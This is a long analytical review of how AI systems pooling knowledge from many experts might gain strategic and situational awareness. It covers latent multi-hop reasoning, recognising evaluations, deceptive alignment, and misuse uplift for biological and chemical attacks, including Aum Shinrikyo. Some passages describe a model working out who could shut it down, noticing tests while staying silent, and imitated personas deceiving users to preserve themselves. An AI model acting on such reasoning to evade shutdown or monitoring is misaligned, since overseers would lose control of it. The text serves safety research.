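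The first farmer has tried all three treatments together, which gave 8, and all except fertiliser, which gave 4. The difference is twice the effect of fertiliser, so that effect is 2. But this farmer can't separate the effect of irrigation from that of mulch. The second farmer has also tried all three, which gave 8, and all except mulch, which gave 6. So the effect of mulch is 1, but this farmer can't separate the effect of irrigation from that of fertiliser.

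Neither farmer can work out what irrigation alone would give. A model that has learned from both records can start at 8 and subtract twice the effect of each missing treatment, which gives the correct answer, $8-4-2=2$.

The calculation works because the effects add up. If fertiliser helped only on irrigated fields, the same sum could give the wrong answer, and no one could detect the problem from either record. Experts in different fields may well be missing this kind of interaction.

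It also matters that the farmers wrote down only what they had seen. Suppose each of them also published guesses about every other combination, assuming that any effects they couldn't separate were equal in size. Cunningham conjectures that the model would then learn the average of their beliefs. It would predict 2.5 for a field without fertiliser, although the first farmer knows the answer is 4.

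Cunningham couldn't find a clear example of a factual question that a language model can answer correctly but no person can. The closest cases were tasks such as writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode. Translating between two languages when no living person knows both would be a better example, but Cunningham knew of no test confirming that a model can do this.

### Linking facts from separate documents

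Researchers have tested the ability more directly by teaching a model facts in separate documents and then asking a question that requires several of them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a chatbot (trained a finished model further) on distances between "City 50337" and various known cities. No document identified the city, but the model combined clues from many documents with what it already knew to work out that it was Paris, and could then answer questions about its food.

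A task that looks much simpler proved harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned each fact and usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even after training on similar questions about 450 other sets of people and cities.

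The result depended on how the models got the facts. They could sometimes answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They also had some success when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model might be asked who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy on such questions was about 20%, compared with about 65% when the researchers asked for the real fact on its own.

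Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model stores "Hay" in one form as the answer to a question about Russ, but needs the name in another form to look up where Hay was born. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it as ordinary text.

Abreu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the case of many experts. They again used their simulated experts, but each one knew only a single cluster of facts. Each test question needed one fact from each of two clusters, so no expert could answer it. A language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) learned the single facts almost perfectly and got 34% of the test questions right. Guessing the most common suitable answer, or using similar shortcuts, would get 20%.

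Three changes to the training or the test tell us more about what limits joining:

- Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples of experts combining facts within their own cluster, up to all 80,000 available. So practice at joining facts in one subject helped the model to join them across subjects.
- More varied phrasing of the single facts raised accuracy from 34% to 37%.
- Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%. This turns the joint question into two ordinary ones, each of which some expert could answer.

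Abreu and colleagues attribute the first result to the model learning whichever solution is simpler. A model can memorise two-step combinations of facts one by one, or learn the single facts and a rule for applying two in a row. With 1,000 people or places and 20 kinds of relation, there are up to 20,000 single facts but up to 400,000 two-step combinations, so the rule becomes the simpler solution as the number of examples grows.

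Tests on real facts have a different weakness, which is that a model may simply remember the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that had often seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together could answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

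More recent models are much better at joining real facts without writing out their reasoning. Around January 2026, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%, though Greenblatt couldn't completely rule out that it had written out reasoning that was hidden from him. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. An informal 24-question test later in 2026 found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle roughly four or five steps, up from two or three for its predecessor.

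Greenblatt also tested a simple form of the pasting strategy. When the prompt contained tables with all the necessary facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all of the two-step and three-step questions and over 75% of the four-step questions. So the difficulty lies largely in retrieving facts from memory in the right order, and a user or program can remove most of it by fetching the facts for the model.

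### Do the failures protect us?

Two experiments from 2026 explain the remaining failures differently. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in texts that combined facts, such as the birthday of somebody's closest friend. In the best condition, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about people in this group. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, accuracy was 1% or 2% under every condition, even though the same model recalled 82% of the single facts about them.

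If large models work the same way, they will be worst at joining facts without writing out their reasoning when the facts come from subjects that nobody has written about together. That would offer some protection against a composite author, whose advantage is supposed to come from unfamiliar combinations. But the models tested had at most 774 million parameters and had to answer without written reasoning. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether the related facts that naturally appear together in long documents would be enough to teach the skill.

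Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes the failure to how fine-tuning stores a new fact. Suppose a model learns that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. It can repeat this, but when someone asks for her country's head of state, it often names her old country's. Shi found that the model's internal state for the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" still resembled its state for the old country. Replacing that state with the one the model has when it reads "Japan" largely restored its ability to name the right head of state.

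Shi then added a term to the training that penalises the difference between the two states:

$$L_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h-e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state at the end of the phrase, and $e$ is its state after reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Across three models, ordinary fine-tuning gave 30% accuracy on two-step questions that used a new fact. The new method, which used no two-step examples in training, gave 62% to 71%, above the 51% to 54% the models scored with facts they already knew.

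The two results are reasonably consistent. Japan appears in very many contexts, so the model can already use it as a starting point, while Karmim's invented people appear in very few. In both cases, a fact becomes usable when the model represents it in a form that the next step can use. Shi's method shows that a developer can sometimes achieve this with a small change to training, so it would be risky to treat the failure to combine facts as a lasting safeguard.

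These experiments are also only indirect evidence about personas. The failures occur within a single subject, such as marriages and birthplaces, so they don't look like a barrier between a biologist's knowledge and a chemist's. But Abreu's experts all wrote in the same templates, so the model couldn't tell them apart by style. A direct test of partition would give each expert a distinctive style, then check whether the model could answer a question in one style using facts it learned in another.

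A model that can write out its reasoning can probably combine what it learned from many experts. Its ability to do this without writing out the steps matters more for supervision. If a model has to write the intermediate steps of a harmful plan, someone can read them, which is one reason Balesni and colleagues studied the problem. Models since GPT-4 have become better at combining knowledge without written steps, which makes that protection less reliable.

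### Two literatures and one discovery

Joining two fields might also produce knowledge that nobody had, which would matter more than answering trivia questions that anyone could look up in two steps. In the classic example, from 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers. One set reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict too much in the cold, often had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped together easily. The other set reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump.

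The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson put their findings together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed the constriction in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another illness.

Swanson's method became known as literature-based discovery. *BioVerge* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that propose biomedical hypotheses, is based on the premise that published papers contain undiscovered knowledge that automated systems can extract. Swanson's reasoning was short: fish oil changes the blood in a certain way, patients would benefit from that change, so fish oil may help them. The difficult part was noticing that the two sets of papers belonged together. A model with partitioned knowledge would have the same difficulty,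 because nobody would know to paste one answer into the other prompt.

*MOOSE-Star* (2026) separates these two abilities. Its system first searches for ideas that might inspire a hypothesis, then combines them. The researchers tested it on papers from October 2025, which were not in its training data. In one detailed case, it found both ideas behind a paper and combined them into a hypothesis close to the paper's own. The system was reconstructing an existing hypothesis, but it did both parts of Swanson's job.

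*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) comes closer to real prediction. Its system generates hypotheses from older papers, and a language model scores how well later papers match them, with at least 6 out of 10 counting as a hit. In one case, the system used only papers from before November 2024, and the match appeared 15 months later. The version that scored highest for originality and for combining fields had a lower hit rate than a simpler version. The paper suggests that a hypothesis without a match may be ahead of its field, but it may also be wrong, and the test can't distinguish the two. *BioVerge* likewise found signs of a trade-off between exploration and accuracy.

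General scientific reasoning skills also seem to carry over between fields. For *CrossTrace*, Bouras (2026) collected 1,389 records of the reasoning that led from earlier work to a new hypothesis, mostly in biomedicine and AI. Models trained on a balanced mixture of fields did better than those trained on a single field. This is evidence that learning to reason well in one subject helps in another, which is different from knowing that a particular fact about fish oil matters for Raynaud's.

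### Is a joint discovery still breadth?

A system that made Swanson's discovery would be no better than the best Raynaud's specialist at diagnosing or treating known cases, and would know no more about fish oil than the best nutritionist. It would have added one short inference connecting what the two experts know, so on this description it exceeds people only in the breadth of its knowledge.

But whether fish oil treats Raynaud's is also a question within the specialist's own field, and for a while the system would answer it better than the specialist. Cunningham's super-strong standard compares the computer with the best person on each question, and interpolation is one way to exceed that standard. A system with pooled knowledge will therefore tend to break a strict rule against outperforming the best expert on any question.

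A more workable rule would compare the model with an expert who has good colleagues in other fields and time to talk to them. By that standard, the fish-oil hypothesis is within the limit, because a Raynaud's specialist and a nutritionist could have reached it in one conversation. But 300 fields form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, so human experts will never explore most of these combinations.

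The distinction also weakens if the system builds on its own discoveries. One joint result gives it a single fact that the specialists lack. But if it confirms that result, keeps it private and combines it with later ones, it may eventually know far more about Raynaud's than any specialist, even if a well-chosen pair of experts could have done every step. This gap would grow more slowly if the system published its results, because the specialists could catch up. The need for experiments would also slow it, since Swanson's hypothesis took an afternoon to reason out but needed a clinical trial to check.

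## Whether wide knowledge gives a system strategic awareness

A model that can combine expert knowledge from many fields might also work out who holds power, how they keep it, and what would happen if the model itself had power. One worry is that a breadth-only system would gain this understanding as a by-product of its wide knowledge.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of AI system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. It meets three conditions:

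1. Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
2. Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
3. Strategic awareness: the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

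To meet the third condition, a system should be able to say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Most adults can answer both questions sensibly without being experts in anything, so a system doesn't need wide knowledge to have some strategic awareness. But strategic awareness comes in degrees, as Carlsmith notes, and wide knowledge could make the system's answers much more detailed.

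Carlsmith applies the term "strategic awareness" only to systems that plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans well but models only the game. A text predictor could have excellent models of politics and still not qualify, because it doesn't use them to pursue any goal. Wide knowledge doesn't by itself make a system plan, so knowledge and planning are easier to assess separately if "strategic awareness" means only having an accurate model of power, whether or not the system plans with it.

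*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. A model could explain in detail how dictators keep their armies loyal without representing itself as a program that a company can switch off. Another model could recognise every test but have almost no knowledge of politics. A system needs some of both kinds of knowledge to answer Carlsmith's questions about itself.

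### Does the system outperform the best humans?

In any single field, a breadth-only system fails the first condition, because it only ties with the best human. But most tasks on Carlsmith's list draw on several fields. Planning a military campaign, for example, takes logistics, engineering, meteorology and an understanding of the enemy's politics. The system by definition only matches the best strategist if military strategy counts as one field, but it may be well ahead if strategy counts as a combination of fields, because no strategist is also a first-rate engineer and meteorologist.

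Real generals, however, plan with a staff. The system's only advantage over a general with a good staff is that it avoids their misunderstandings and handovers. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human agents, and observes that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, not unaided individuals. So the system easily meets the condition if "the best humans" means individuals, but meets it barely or not at all if the phrase includes organisations.

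Meeting the condition is also less alarming than it sounds, because Carlsmith deliberately set it low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. Carlsmith prefers a stricter threshold, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. A breadth-only system would never do single-field work better, though it might well do it more cheaply.

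### From general knowledge to a plan

The worry about strategic awareness assumes a series of steps, and breadth contributes less to each one than to the one before:

| Step | What breadth supplies | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of machine learning, institutions, law, computer security and psychology | All of it | Nothing |
| A joined picture of who holds power and how | The separate parts | Pooled knowledge, and sources that are right about power |
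| The system's own place in the picture | General facts about AI systems | Evidence that it is one of them, and facts about its circumstances |
| Planning with the picture | Nothing | An objective and a way to act |

Suppose a company runs a model on rented computers, and somebody asks who could shut the model down. An engineer would know which machines run it. A lawyer would know which regulator could order a shutdown and how long an appeal might delay it. A security specialist would ask whose accounts control the machines, and a psychologist might doubt that a junior employee would act at 3 a.m. without a manager's permission. A system with all four kinds of knowledge could combine them into an answer that none of the four experts could give alone.

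Wide knowledge would give the system only a general answer about who controls it. Textbooks don't cover who is on duty tonight or which accounts they hold. The system would need the company's messages and records to learn that, and a much less knowledgeable system with access to them could have a better idea of who actually controls it.

A system's picture of power also depends on who has written about it. Historians and political scientists write a great deal about power, while many of the people who hold it have good reasons to keep quiet. A system that imitates people may also copy their common mistakes about politics. At best, a breadth-only system would understand power as well as the best political scientists do, with some improvement from its knowledge of other fields. Revolutions might still surprise it, as they still surprise political scientists.

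For the third step, the system needs evidence about itself. A pre-trained model's training data includes plenty of text about language models, but this doesn't establish that the model is one. To continue a letter by a Victorian doctor, the model has to represent the doctor, and representing that a computer is making the prediction doesn't help. Stronger evidence usually comes later, when developers put the model in a chat format, tell it that it is an AI assistant, and train it on answers in which an assistant describes itself.

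Wide knowledge doesn't make a system engage in agentic planning. Carlsmith gives the example of a text predictor that receives the opening words of "an excellent business plan" and writes the rest. The plan may be very good, but the predictor is engaging in agentic planning only if it produces the plan to promote some objective of its own.

### Would a hidden planner know that its actions reach the outside world?

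Planning might also appear in the system without anybody adding it. Cohen and Hutter restate a 2008 argument for this by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A very good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention, and it needs a goal to decide this, which is to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with the world's resources, so the part of the system that directs attention would try to take control of the world in order to predict better.

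Cohen and Hutter call this part the "subagent". They point out that predicting what a person will do next is a very short-term goal, which gives the subagent little reason to conquer anything. But their main reply is about what the subagent would believe:

1. To pursue a goal, the subagent needs a model of what its actions do.
2. If two models explain past experience equally well and one is much simpler, the subagent is unlikely to take the complicated one seriously.
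3. In the simpler one, Model N, the subagent's actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction. Nothing after that matters to its goal.
4. In the complicated one, Model M, its actions also affect planet Earth, through the computer that runs the system.
5. The subagent's actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation finished, so Model N explains everything so far.
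6. The subagent will therefore not understand its actions as affecting the outside world.

The fifth premise fits the way language models train. At each position in a document, the model receives the words that the author wrote, so its predictions never change what it reads next. A computation could in principle affect the outside world by accident, for example by making the hardware misbehave. But engineers work hard to prevent this, and a subagent that relies on Model N has no reason to look for such effects.

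A system can know a great deal about Earth, including the computer it runs on, without being able to predict the effects of each action it could take. Cohen and Hutter accept that the subagent must understand the outside world, because this helps it predict people who live there. But to choose between actions, it needs a model of what would follow from each of them, including those it never takes, and a description of Earth contains only the actions that really happen. Model M therefore needs an extra component that changes the state of one particular computer in that description to match each action under consideration.

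Cohen and Hutter put no number on the difference in simplicity, but a standard version of Occam's razor halves a model's initial odds for each extra bit in its description. If $L_M$ and $L_N$ are the lengths of the two descriptions in bits, and $D$ is everything the subagent has observed, then

$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=2^{-(L_M-L_N)}\times\frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid N)}$$

During training, both models explain the observations equally well, so the last fraction is 1. If Model M takes 20 extra bits, the odds against it are about a million to one.

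This is a good answer to the claim that wide knowledge leads to strategic planning by itself, because it assumes the system has all the knowledge in the world. Its weak point is that the gap between the two models may be small. A system that already represents language models and data centres in detail may need only a short addition to represent its own computation as a language model running in a data centre. Wide knowledge could therefore make Model M easier to add. But training gives the subagent no reason to adopt Model M as long as it predicts nothing better than Model N does.

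Cohen and Hutter make a related argument against the idea of "deceptive alignment", in which a subagent realises that it is in training, imitates people well to protect itself from changes, and pursues its own goal after release. They argue that the subagent need not believe in a world that lasts beyond the next adjustment to the network, or identify itself with anything in that world. Existing planning algorithms work without such beliefs. They also argue that the subagent wouldn't survive training. Its only useful job would be to approve the imitation every time, which is so trivial that training should replace it with something simpler or more useful. They concede that this second point depends on how developers build the network and isn't decisive.

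### People as a source of goals

Bengio and colleagues describe how goals can enter a model's output without a hidden planner. People write much of their text to achieve some goal. A model that predicts a loan application well has to represent somebody who wants the loan, so it will write what that person would write to get it. The prompt doesn't need to mention the goal, because the model can infer it from the kind of person who seems to be writing.

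Model N does not protect against this. A subagent may have no use for a world beyond its computation, but an imitated person's plans concern the outside world from the start. An imitated loan applicant, for example, knows that there is a bank. The two arguments are therefore compatible, and Michael Cohen is an author of both papers.

Cohen and Hutter do answer a related argument, that an imitator of people who plan must contain a planning routine. They agree that it might. For the task of getting some computers manufactured, the routine could produce a list of emails to send and bank transfers to make. But nobody will make the computers unless something sends the emails and transfers the money, and nothing inside the imitator does that.

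This reply fails when somebody runs the imitator as an agent with tools. Ordinary software then passes the model's output to an email program or a bank's website and feeds back the result. Bengio and colleagues note that even a model trained only to predict text can pursue goals this way if the software states them in every prompt. Each output is then a sample of what a person with those goals would write. The model and software together can also meet Carlsmith's second condition, because an agentic planner may consist of parts that don't plan on their own and may get its objective from whoever assigns the task.

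Model N holds up better, at least for a while. Its central premise becomes false once tools return results, because the system's actions then have visible effects on the outside world. Each result to which Model M assigns twice the probability that Model N does doubles the odds in favour of Model M, so 20 such results would cancel a handicap of 20 bits. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so a subagent that formed in training wouldn't necessarily revise its beliefs. If developers later train the model on records of its own tool use, those records supply the evidence for Model M. If they also reward it for results, it is no longer an imitation learner.

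Cohen and Hutter's basic claim, that a good imitator does what a person would do, holds up most clearly. It applies to bank transfers as much as to words. A model that imitates an office manager should pay the invoices rather than try to seize power, since very few office managers would try to seize power in that situation.

Bengio and colleagues' argument also holds, and tools make it more worrying by turning the persona's words into actions. But the argument depends on the persona having the wrong goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest that many kinds of people, in the AI's position, would want more freedom and would try to preserve themselves, deceiving the user if necessary. A model imitating such a person would act this way only if it treated that person as being in the AI's position, which takes situational awareness.

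### How much models know about their own situation

The Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark from 2024, includes a test, Stages-Oversight, of whether a model can distinguish evaluation prompts from prompts in ordinary use. According to *Exploring Out of Context Reasoning OOCR Fine Tuning in LLMs*, models probably acquire this ability in pre-training, from research papers, articles and code that describe how developers build and test them. If so, the ability comes partly from wide knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models recognise evaluations better, across several model families. Larger models know more, but they are also better at almost everything else, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

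Most tested models have also had reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say where their awareness came from. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) includes two sizes of Olmo 3, a model family whose developer publishes copies from each stage of training. This made it possible to test a version that had only learned to predict text.

The researchers first looked at the models' internal states. They used 16 pairs of prompts, which differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator, to find a direction that separates the two cases. The same direction also separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real chatbot conversations in all six models they studied, and in the Olmo models that had only learned to predict text. At each network's best layer, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random conversation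 at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is modest evidence of situational awareness. Benchmark questions differ from chats in topic, style and length, so a model could tell them apart by those features alone. Heidari and colleagues reply that their 16 pairs were matched in those respects, so the direction itself probably doesn't reflect them. Even so, a model could represent "this looks like a test" without representing that it is the one being tested.

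The researchers also had another AI model judge whether the answers showed any awareness of a test. The table gives the share of answers with at least a weak or ambiguous sign:

| Stage of training | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Then imitation of example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Then training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
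| Then training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The largest proportional rise in signs that the models had noticed a test came when they learned to imitate example answers. They also got better at internally separating tests from conversations at that stage. Because this stage doesn't reward results, a pure imitator can gain situational awareness, although the example answers may come from other AI systems instead of people. Nearly all the additional signs were weak or ambiguous, and clear statements stayed below 1 in 150 answers at every stage. The internal signal only weakly predicted which answers would mention a test, so a model's silence is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

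More reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to mention that it is being evaluated, even when its background knowledge stays the same. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of the larger OLMo 3 reasoning model that share their pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. The newer version had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning and mentioned being in an evaluation roughly twice as often. Breadth of knowledge can't explain that difference. Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that OLMo's training is quite unlike that of the leading models, so the same may not hold for them.

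A model trained only to predict text may be more aware of its situation than it appears. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of such a model's answer can make it perform almost as well as its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. An ability that first appears after further training may therefore have been present already, needing only the right opening words to bring it out, and situational awareness could be one such ability.

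OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of some alignment tests. However, none of these studies measures strategic awareness. Recognizing a test is very weak evidence that a model understands what it could gain by acting differently in one.

### Removing goals instead of knowledge

If the danger comes from combining knowledge with goals, developers could remove the goals and keep the knowledge. The best-developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It would only estimate the probability that a statement is true.

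Bengio describes an early version in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The system would keep track of every plausible explanation of its data instead of settling on one. Before anyone took a proposed action, it would search for a plausible explanation under which the action causes major harm, and would reject the action if it found one. The serious danger is that the system will miss the only explanation under which the action leads to disaster, and so approve the action with confidence.

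In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs goals, intelligence and the ability to affect the world, which overlap with Aguirre's three properties. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has intelligence but no goals, and its only action is to give a probability. It also keeps no memory between questions, and people can ask it about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or its answers affect nothing. This was partly meant to keep the system from having situational awareness.

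*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the system's ignorance. Its "Predictor" may forecast the effects of its own answers, so it could have full situational and strategic awareness. The Predictor's safety is supposed to come from having no stake in what happens. An economist can likewise predict that publishing a forecast will start a bank run without wanting one.

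Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor disinterested. First, the data records who made each statement and when. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The system records that the company said this on a certain date, and treats the product's actual safety as a separate question. A person's ambitions likewise become evidence about that person instead of a pattern for the system to continue, which is how the design addresses the problem of imitated goals. Second, training never rewards a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may add those outcomes to the data for a later version, but may not use them to choose between versions.

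Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor $Q$ has an upper limit:

$$\nu_t\{Q:\ Q \text{ is dangerous}\}\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the distribution of Predictors that training could have produced by step $t$. If the possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for $R_{\text{shell}}$ and 1,000 for $C_{\text{bad}}$, the limit is one in a million.

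They expect the share to be tiny because a Predictor could bring about a major harm only by underestimating the risk on many separate questions, in ways that fit together. They expect the multiplier to be small because nothing in the training points towards harm. They have argued for both estimates but have not measured either. The limit is only as reassuring as these two numbers, and a multiplier of a billion would make it meaningless.

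Unlike a breadth-only imitator, a Scientist AI isn't held to the level of human experts, so a successful one might exceed them in depth as well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as a bet that developers can channel growing ability into explanation instead of open-ended agency. The data format and the rule about rewards could also be useful for a system limited to human ability, though such a system would then predict what is true instead of what people would write.

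Much of the design is still missing. Bengio and colleagues state what converting raw text into suitable data must achieve, but don't supply a finished method. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data, questions written to trick the system, or several Predictors that interact. They also admit that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that their requirement to explain predictions through written statements only partly solves this. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to use alongside other controls that don't all fail for the same reasons.

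The guarantee also covers only the Predictor itself, and a user can make a Predictor part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and reporting what happened. The resulting agent gets its goal from the user and its situational awareness from the reports. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system check each answer for likely harm, but that protects people only if whoever runs the system leaves the check in place.

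## Misuse that needs biology, chemistry and computing expertise together

A model with no goals of its own can still help someone do harm, because the user supplies the intention and acts on the answers. The model doesn't need to plan or to know what it is. Breadth matters because some of the worst uses of science require expertise in biology, chemistry and computing together, and hardly anyone is an expert in all three.

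An attacker who lacks a skill can spend years learning it or try to recruit somebody who has it, but that person may call the police, as Aguirre pointed out. Suppose one expert in 20 would agree to help, and half of those who refuse would call the police. Each approach then has a 0.05 chance of producing a recruit and a 0.475 chance of producing a police report. If the attacker keeps asking until one or the other happens, the chance of finding a recruit first is

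$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.475}\approx 0.095$$

The chance of recruiting two experts from different fields before anyone calls the police is about 0.009, and for three experts it is below 0.001. A careful attacker would have better odds by approaching only sympathetic people, but each extra field still means more people know about the plan. With a system that answers questions from all three fields, the attacker doesn't need to recruit these experts, just as someone might be able to seize power with fewer accomplices.

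*Uplift* is how much an AI system increases someone's ability to cause harm beyond what their other resources allow. For example, a model that repeats the contents of a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns and understands the textbook.

### A plan with three stages

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps this kind of risk as a chain of steps that leads from what a model can do to the harm that follows. A short chain with invented numbers shows what breadth adds. Suppose a group has to get through three stages. The first two need expert knowledge from two different fields, and the group has a 0.1 chance of success at each. The third is hands-on work, where its chance is 0.05. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the plan is the product of the three:

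| Help available | First field | Second field | Hands-on work | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Expert advice in one field | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Expert advice in both fields | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Perfect advice in both fields | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Advice in one field makes the group five times as likely to succeed, and advice in both makes it 25 times as likely, so the gains from breadth multiply. But however good the advice is, the group's overall chance of success cannot exceed 0.05 unless the hands-on stage becomes easier.

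The group would get the same 25-fold gain from two narrow systems, one for each field, so in this simple version the danger comes from how many fields the group can get help with. A single broad system does better only when the fields affect each other, for example when a sensible choice in one field ruins the work in another.

### When the stages are not independent

Multiplying the chances is correct only if success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next, but real groups differ a lot in competence. In an extreme case, one group in ten always succeeds at the first two stages and succeeds at the third half the time, while the other nine fail at everything. The average chances are still 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, but the chance that a randomly chosen group completes the plan is 0.05, a hundred times the figure from multiplying.

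In this case, advice about the first two stages makes no difference, because the competent group doesn't need it and the others still fail at the hands-on work. So if the same people tend to be good at everything, the danger without AI is greater than in the simple calculation, and the uplift from AI is smaller. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two cases.

Advice can also make the hands-on stage easier. Somebody who understands all three stages can choose a plan with a less demanding final stage, or work out why an attempt failed. If this raises the chance of success at the final stage from 0.05 to 0.2, the overall chance with expert advice in both fields rises from 0.0125 to 0.05. One broad system would probably have a real advantage over several narrow ones here, because it could weigh difficulties in one field against those in another.

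The 0.05 also has to be the chance that at least one of the attempts the group can afford succeeds. If it were the chance for a single attempt, and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 40% of the time. In practice a group that doesn't know what went wrong will often repeat its mistake, and each failure uses up money and may attract attention.

### Money and trained members were not enough

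The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known historical test of this kind of model. It was very rich, had members with graduate training in chemistry and biology, and could work for years on its own property. Recruitment was also less of a problem for it than for most attackers, because its members already belonged to a secretive organisation.

The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried for years to make biological weapons, but its attempts to use them apparently killed nobody. It had more success with chemical weapons. In 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds, according to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. The cult had hoped to kill far more.

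The biological failures fit the three-stage model quite well, since money and training should help most with the early stages and leave the practical work still to be done. The chemical attack fits less well, because the model treats a plan as either a complete success or a complete failure, and a partly successful attack can still kill people. We can't tell from one case which stage mattered most. The cult relied on trusted members who weren't necessarily the best specialists, and it attacked the subway in a hurry as the police prepared to raid its buildings. An AI with expert knowledge might have corrected some of the cult's scientific mistakes, but probably not its bad management.

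Government programmes have had similar trouble. In the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that large budgets and written procedures didn't guarantee success, because much of the necessary skill existed only in experienced teams. Soviet scientists took years to get a process working at a new plant, even though another plant had already documented it.

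Skill of this kind is called *tacit knowledge*: people learn it by doing and seldom write it down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, describe three kinds:

- **Weak** tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down, or has written down somewhere obscure.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of a pianist.
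- **Communal** tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise.

An imitation learner should be best at the weak kind, because it may have read the obscure document. It can describe somatic skills but can't practise them for the user. If a team's communal knowledge consists of what each specialist knows plus what they have learned about fitting their work together, a breadth-only system with pooled knowledge could supply the first part and perhaps some of the second.

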